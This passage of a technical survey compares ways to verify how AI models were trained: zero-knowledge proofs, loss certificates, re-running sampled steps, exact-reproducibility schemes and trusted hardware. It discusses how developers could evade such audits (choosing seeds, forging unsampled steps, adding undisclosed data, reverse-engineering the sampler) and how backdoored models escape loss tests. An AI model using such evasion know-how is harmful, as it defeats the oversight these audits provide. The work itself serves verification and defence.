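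The biggest assumption is that the GPUs processed the published inputs, which the openings do not prove. The network device may not observe the embeddings either, because they may never leave the machine that looks them up. To confirm that the GPUs used these inputs, the auditor needs proofs of sampled training steps that start from the opened inputs and lead to values the device did observe. Even a data check that takes little compute therefore depends on proving some of the training, which adds the compute those proofs require and leaves out whatever sampling misses.

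## Can a proof skip the training steps and certify only the result?

A developer could also skip the training steps and prove only that the finished weights have some property, such as a low error on a set of test texts. The work this takes doesn't depend on the number of training steps, whereas the work of proving the full training trajectory, $W=A(D,W_0,s)$, grows with every step. But many different training runs can end in weights with the same property, so how much the proof reveals about training depends on the property chosen.

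### Distance from the best possible model

Tan and colleagues prove that a simple model lies close to the best possible model for the committed data, which almost fixes its weights. Their method needs a strongly convex loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Such a loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $m$ and has a single lowest point, $w^*$.

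With one weight, the slope $L'(w)$ is zero at $w^*$ and rises by at least $m$ for every unit that $w$ increases. At a distance $d$ from the lowest point, the slope is therefore at least $md$ in size, which means that

$$|w-w^*|\le\frac{|L'(w)|}{m}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $w^*$, so nobody has to find the best model to know how far away it is. With many weights, the length of the gradient replaces the slope.

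The curvature $m$ is usually hard to calculate. However, developers often add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ to the loss to keep weights small, and this guarantees a curvature of at least $\lambda$ if the rest of the loss is convex. Take

$$L(w)=(w-3)^2+\tfrac12w^2,$$

where $\lambda=1$. The slope is $3w-6$, so the best weight is 2. If training stopped at 2.1, the slope is 0.3 and the proof gives a distance of at most 0.3. The true distance is 0.1. The bound is loose because the real curvature is 3, but it is never too small.

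The prover commits to the data and the weights, computes the gradient over the whole dataset inside the proof, and shows that the gradient's length divided by $\lambda$ is below a stated limit. Rounding could make the result too small, so the prover carries lower and upper bounds through every calculation and uses the upper bound at the end.

On five datasets with 30,000 to a million records, the proof for a logistic regression took between 13 minutes and 4.9 hours. All the models were provably within 0.0084 of the optimum. The Boolean circuit, which works on single bits, was up to 246 times smaller than in a proof of 1,000 passes through the data. The arithmetic circuit, which works on field elements, was up to 5 times smaller. Carrying two bounds requires many comparisons, which are awkward in a finite field. This probably explains most of the difference. The provers discussed so far mostly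 use field arithmetic, so the smaller saving better indicates what they would gain.

This proof also prevents a kind of cheating that a proof of the trajectory allows. A developer who chooses the random seed can train many models honestly and keep the one it likes best. Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models with different seeds on each dataset. On the worst dataset, at least one seed flipped the answer for 13.5% of the records that the reference model had classified with some confidence. Among 1,000 random models within 0.01 of the optimum, none flipped any of these answers.

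But the attack only works if training stops well short of the optimum. In another of the paper's experiments, 1,000 models trained on one of the same datasets all ended within 0.00001 of the optimum, so choosing a seed would gain a cheater almost nothing.

An optimum-vicinity proof also ties the model to the committed data, because those data determine where the optimum is. If a developer secretly trained on extra records that moved the model noticeably, the gradient on the committed data would be too large and the proof would fail. The proof doesn't show which algorithm the developer used or how much computation the training took, but few people would care about either for a logistic regression.

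### Why this fails for deep networks

A deep network has no unique best set of weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's output. A layer of 1,024 neurons has about $10^{2640}$ equivalent orderings, so distance from one particular optimum is a poor measure of how good a network's weights are.

A small gradient also stops being evidence of a good model. The loss $(w^2-1)^2$ has two lowest points, at −1 and 1, but its slope is also zero at $w=0$, the top of the hill between them. *Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) points out that a flat training curve can mean that a network has reached the best solution or that it is stuck in a poor one. The paper suggests searching for a better model of the same kind. Finding one proves that the original was not optimal, but failing to find one doesn't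 prove that it was, unless the search provably covers all the alternatives.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not apply to the networks that Kaizen handles. Even if it did, it would save little in pretraining, because it replaces many passes through the data with one, and frontier developers typically go through most of their data only about once. Computing a single gradient over the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would take about as much computation as the whole training run.

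### Testing whether a finished network is stable

Four of the same researchers have since proposed a certificate for deep networks in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026). The prover runs a handful of extra training steps on the finished model, using random examples from the committed dataset. At each step, it records the sharpness, which is roughly how much a small change to the weights in the worst direction would raise the loss. If the sharpness varies a lot from step to step, the model probably works less well on new data.

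For the image network VGG-11, proving 5 training steps on small batches would take an estimated 89 minutes, while proving 150 passes through the data, or about 470,000 steps, would take 118,671 hours. Both estimates are based on Kaizen's published speed. The 80,000-fold saving comes from proving fewer steps, since the prover is no faster at each one.

The measure did detect some bad training. One test compared a normal network with one trained on data in which 1% of the images were poisoned with a hidden trigger that makes the network misbehave. The two were equally accurate on ordinary test images, but the poisoned network's score was 16 times higher. Across 1,152 honestly trained networks, the score also tracked the gap between training and test performance better than older measures.

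These are correlations on small image networks. The proof certifies only the score, and Tan and colleagues state that it does not prove the link between the score and performance on new data. They add that there may be no measure that can detect every kind of tampering, and they assume that the committed dataset is authentic. A developer that trained on extra data could still get a good score on the committed part.

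### Proving the loss on texts that an auditor picks

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, leaves the training data out of the proof. The developer first commits to the weights of a language model. The auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token. The commitment comes first because a developer that knew the texts in advance could train the model on them.

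For texts of 512 tokens on one A100, the reported proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Softmax takes up more than half of the proving time for the smaller models. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The developer must also commit to the weights, which takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, but it can reuse this commitment for later audits.

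No published experiment appears to have produced a complete proof this way. The paper's totals are sums of benchmarks for selected operations, which ran on artificial numbers instead of a real model's weights. In the comparison across model sizes, which includes the 13-billion-weight model, the times for non-linear operations are interpolated. It is unclear whether the totals include the commitments to intermediate values, which the prover must make again for each audit. The totals are still plausible, since they imply about 0.26 seconds per token for 13 billion weights, compared with 0.39 seconds for zkLLM on a model of that size, though with texts four times as long.

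An auditor might want to test a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on a thousand texts of 512 tokens each. In the published estimates, a model 104 times as large takes only 8.3 times as long to prove. If that trend continued, the proof for each text would take about 10 minutes. If proving time instead grew in proportion to the number of weights, each proof would take 68 minutes.

| Item | GPU-hours |
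|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once | 14–16 |
| Proving the loss on 1,000 texts | 170–1,100 |
| Training run | 26 million |

The audit would therefore add less than 0.005% to the run's compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost at most about $2,300. Even if the missing parts of the proof made the audit ten times slower, the cost would hardly matter to a frontier developer.

The overhead factor is no better than before. An H100 could run the thousand texts through the model in about 17 minutes, so the proof takes roughly 600 to 4,000 times as long. The audit is feasible because it covers only about a ninety-millionth of the FLOP in the training run.

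A thousand texts are also enough to measure the loss fairly well. If the loss varied between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average would usually be accurate to within 0.03. *zkLLMPoT* cites published results in which training a model on biomedical papers lowered its loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a change an auditor could easily detect.

### What the loss does not reveal about training

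A proof of the loss doesn't show where the weights came from. Suppose one company trains a medical model on licensed papers and another uses stolen copies. If both models reach a loss of 0.99, both companies can prove it, and the proofs wouldn't show which one used the stolen copies. Someone who stole the finished weights could prove the same loss without training anything. The proof also doesn't show how much compute the developer used, whether it skipped a safety filter, or what order it presented the data in.

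An auditor could try to infer the training data from the loss, since models often do better on examples they have seen, but this is unreliable. In a test on an image network, Tan and colleagues tried to use the loss to tell 1,000 training images from 1,000 others. The loss scored 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and their own sharpness measure reached only 0.556. A language model that has memorised a long passage may have an unusually low loss on it, so an auditor who suspects that a particular book was used could sometimes find evidence of it, but an ordinary loss would not show that the book was absent.

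The result also covers only the texts the auditor picked. A model with a hidden trigger can behave normally on all of them, and a low loss on given text is weak evidence of how the model would answer a dangerous question. The auditor can test for such behaviour, but each test covers only its own inputs.

### Is it a proof of training?

The term usually has a narrower meaning. Garg and colleagues introduced the zkPoT for owners who want to show that they trained a model "according to the correct specification". A 2026 survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, uses the term the same way. The appendix of *zkLLMPoT* also does so when it describes earlier work, but the paper's own proof does not meet that definition.

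The paper defends its approach on practical grounds. Proving every step of training takes far too much computation for language models, and the harm the paper addresses is a false claim about the finished model, such as a developer advertising an improvement that the model does not have. To check such a claim, an auditor only needs to know how the model performs. The paper calls its result a "training-outcome certificate" and cautions against treating it as a guarantee of the model's safety or provenance.

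That is a good argument for the method, but it does not justify the name. The same proof would work for weights that nobody had trained, and cryptographically it is a proof of inference with a loss calculation at the end, so "proof of evaluation" would be more accurate. The name also makes one of the paper's comparisons misleading. The paper compares its proving times with Kaizen's time for one training step of a much smaller network, and concludes that *zkLLMPoT* is more efficient "as a training-outcome certificate". But Kaizen's proof shows how the weights changed, while *zkLLMPoT*'s shows how well the weights predict some text.

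The optimum-vicinity proof fits the term better because it ties the model to its training data, although it doesn't show that any particular procedure ran. Its creators' 2026 paper classifies it inconsistently, listing it in one place among proofs of specific properties, separately from proofs of training, and in another place among proofs of training.

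## What does re-running part of the training cost instead?

An auditor can check a sampled step without cryptography by repeating it. She loads the weights the developer saved before the step, runs the same batch through the same program, and compares the result with the weights the developer recorded afterwards. This takes about as much computation as the original step, while a proof takes 1,000 or more times as much.

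For Llama 3.1 405B, re-running one training step on a full batch costs about $54, compared with $54,000 for a fixed-point proof. The re-run also checks every operation in the GPU's own arithmetic, whereas the floating-point blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues checks only a sample. A sampled proof is therefore worth its price only if the auditor must not see the weights and data, or if the result has to convince people who don't trust the auditor.

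### What 1% of the compute buys

| With 1% of the compute of a million-step run | Re-running | Proving at a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the run covered | 1% | 0.001% |
| Steps covered | 10,000 | 10 |
| Tokens covered, for Llama 3.1 405B | 156 billion | 156 million |
| Chance of sampling at least one of 200 forged steps | 87% | 0.2% |

Re-running 1% of the steps would still miss a single forged step 99% of the time. The 87% chance of catching 200 forged steps also assumes that the auditor can start from any step. If the developer saves a complete snapshot only every 1,000 steps, the same budget covers ten stretches of 1,000 steps, and the chance of hitting 200 consecutive forged steps falls to about 1%. Auditing in short windows avoids this drop. The 1% of training that is re-run doesn't include the overhead of recording, such as the few percent that repeatable arithmetic adds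 to training time.

### Early schemes that accept small differences

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for the owner of a stolen model to show that they trained it. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples were used in between. For each pass through the data, the checker finds the pairs of consecutive snapshots that differ most and re-runs the training between them. The checker accepts the proof if the resulting weights are within a set distance of the recorded ones.

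The scheme needs this tolerance because ordinary training is not exactly repeatable. For ResNet-20, a small image network, re-running one step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained networks. Re-running all 78,000 steps gave an error of 96% of that distance, even with the same data order and initial weights, so the checker has to compare short segments.

Jia and colleagues found that one snapshot per pass, which many developers save anyway, was enough to keep the error well below that level. But each pass then has only one segment, so checking even one segment per pass means repeating the whole run. Ten snapshots per pass would cut the checker's work to a tenth but take ten times the storage. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that later work found the original checks unreliable against a dishonest trainer.

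Choi and colleagues responded in 2023 with a stricter scheme, proof-of-training-data. The developer hashes the whole dataset together with a random number of its choice and uses the result as the seed for the initial weights and the data order. Changing a single character in the dataset produces a completely different order, so the developer can't quietly rearrange or replace examples during training.

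The scheme also includes a memorisation test, which needs no re-running. A language model is temporarily better at predicting texts that it has just trained on. For a text $d$ and weights $W$, the test measures

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on held-out texts}-\text{loss on }d.$$

This number jumps at the first snapshot after the model has trained on $d$, then slowly declines. The checker samples 1% of the texts and tests whether the jumps come where they should according to the developer's record.

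The new tests add 1.3% to the compute of the run, not counting any segments the checker re-runs. The main experiment trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens. An A100 at 40% of its peak could do that training in about 15 hours and the tests in 11 minutes. At the proving speed estimated earlier for a model of this size, a full proof would take more than 1,000 GPU-days.

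The memorisation test can reveal that the developer skipped data, but not that it added some, because the checker doesn't know which extra texts to test. Re-running segments can reveal additions, but Choi and colleagues say that small ones can go undetected, so the scheme cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors. The seed also has to be fixed before training, which rules out reinforcement learning. Among the models they examined, which had up to 1 billion weights, the memorisation effect was clearer in larger ones. It was weaker near the end of training.

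### Exact repeats on different GPUs

Requiring a re-run to match the original results exactly prevents a cheater from hiding changes within a tolerance. In 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* extended exact re-runs from a single type of GPU to several.

The GPU calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after every layer, which removes most differences between GPUs. Values near a rounding boundary can still round differently. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, one GPU might get 2.4999 and round to 2, while another gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, and for a fine-tuned GPT-2.

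The scheme is "optimistic" because nobody checks the training unless the client becomes suspicious. If that happens, an auditor repeats the whole run. The trainer and the auditor each store hashes of their snapshots in a Merkle tree, and if the roots differ, they search down the tree for the first snapshot where they disagree. A judge then only has to examine the short stretch of training before that snapshot.

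For the logistic regression whose training Garg and colleagues proved, the paper reports 7 seconds for training and auditing together, compared with 72 seconds for the proof. Garg and colleagues themselves report 4,208 seconds for the proof on a single CPU thread, which would make the gap about 600-fold.

The reported slowdown of 1.2 to 1.4 times is probably too low for ordinary training. The GPT-2 baseline takes 8 seconds for a batch of 512 tokens, which requires only about $3.6\times10^{11}$ FLOP. The GPUs in the test could do that in well under a second at 32-bit precision, so the baseline probably already ran in 64-bit precision. If it did, the reported figure doesn't include the slowdown from switching to 64-bit arithmetic.

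The logs would also be enormous for a frontier model. A GPT-2 step produces 18 to 20 megabytes of compressed log, or about 35 kilobytes per token, although the auditor needs only about twenty entries. Llama 3.1 405B has over 200 times as many values per token, so a log of its whole run would be roughly 120 exabytes. An auditor with the same type of GPU as the developer would not need the log.

### Referees and continuous replay

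*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) proposes a scheme for outsourced training in which a client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results match, the client accepts them. Otherwise, a referee finds the first step where the providers diverge, then the first operation in that step where they differ, and recomputes only that operation. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest.

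To find the step where their runs diverge, the providers re-run part of the training and save snapshots at shorter intervals. If they save 20 snapshots in each round, they repeat less than 6% of the run. With 100 snapshots, they repeat about 1%, but storing the snapshots takes a few terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights.

A library that always adds numbers in the same order makes results match exactly across GPU types, but training a 1-billion-weight Llama model on an A100 takes 67% longer with it. Using two providers therefore takes about 3.3 times the original computation, and every step is checked. At an overhead factor of 1,000, a full proof would take about 300 times as much computation as using two providers.

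However, the library works only on a single GPU and in 32-bit precision, where an A100's peak speed is about a sixteenth of its 16-bit peak. Eight of the nine researchers work at Gensyn, which is building a network of untrusted GPUs for hire and needs this kind of check. To use the check, a frontier developer would have to pay a competitor to repeat the developer's most secret project.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that re-runs parts of training on the developer's own GPUs while training continues. For every update, the system records fingerprints of the data, the weights and the optimiser's values. To fingerprint a weight matrix, it multiplies the matrix by a much narrower one with fixed random directions and hashes the product. Changing the matrix without changing the product requires altering many weights at once. The system keeps the previous state until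 it has randomly decided whether to replay the update, so it can check individual updates without storing the whole history.

In the tests, 1% of updates were replayed, and training slowed by up to 19%. Replaying accounts for about one percentage point of that slowdown, and the rest comes from recording, copying and coordination. Memory use rose by at most 11%. These results are for a language model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, and the overhead might be higher or lower on a cluster of thousands.

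The system's weak point is the program that draws the sample and signs the record, because it runs on machines the developer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume the developer can't forge its behaviour. That may be enough for their main purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but a frontier developer with a lot to hide would have far more reason to reverse-engineer the program. In their formal analysis, they instead assume a cryptographically secure method, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which would be slower.

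| Scheme | Largest model trained in the tests | Training time compared with normal | Checker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning, by Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50 | About the same, apart from saving snapshots | As much as the segments re-run |
| Proof-of-training-data, by Choi and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million weights | About the same, apart from saving snapshots | 1.3% of the run, plus any segments re-run |
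| *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* | GPT-2, 117 million weights (fine-tuning) | 1.2–1.4 times | 1.3–1.7 times the run |
| Verde, by Arun and colleagues | Llama, 1 billion weights | 1.67 times on an A100 | A second full run, plus one operation if there is a dispute |
| Training Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma | GPT-style model, 2 billion weights | Up to 1.19 times, including replays | Checking the record on one CPU core |

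### The price in trust

In most of these schemes, the checker sees what the developer wants to hide. Re-running 1% of a single pass through the data reveals only 1% of the data, but if training makes 200 passes and the checker re-runs a random 1% of each, she sees about 87% of it. Re-running even one step also requires a complete set of weights, and weights from late in the run are nearly as valuable as the finished model. She needs the training code too, and usually the same kind of chips, which may be impossible to buy if the developer designs its own.

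A secured cluster could do the re-running for the verifier. Choi and colleagues suggest one with no outside connections that both sides trust, and Cankaya develops the idea for rival governments. In his draft, devices on the network cables record the developer's computations, but the other side receives only signed hashes. When the other side issues a challenge, the developer loads the original data into the isolated cluster, which repeats a random sample and releases only an answer in an agreed format. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because separate machines repeat the security-critical calculations and compare results. The plan also requires guards, sensors and inspections.

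The computing part of such a cluster could be small. Re-running 1% of the Llama run over the same length of time as the full run would take about 164 GPUs, compared with the 16,384 that trained the model. Cankaya prefers this approach for now and sees zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement if they mature.

A re-run also convinces fewer people than a proof. Anyone can check a published proof without trusting the person who passes it on, but a successful re-run convinces only people who trust the auditor or the cluster. An auditor who finds cheating can have a judge repeat the disputed step, but she has no similar way to show the public that a run was honest.

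Trusted hardware is the other low-overhead option. A chip such as NVIDIA's H100 can run the training in a protected mode and sign a statement about which program it ran, so no outsider has to see the weights or repeat any work. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* mentions a performance penalty but gives no figure, and warns that the guarantees fail completely if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. A company's customers might accept that risk, but Cankaya thinks rival governments are unlikely to, since they would have to trust a commercial chip maker to resist both foreign governments and its own.
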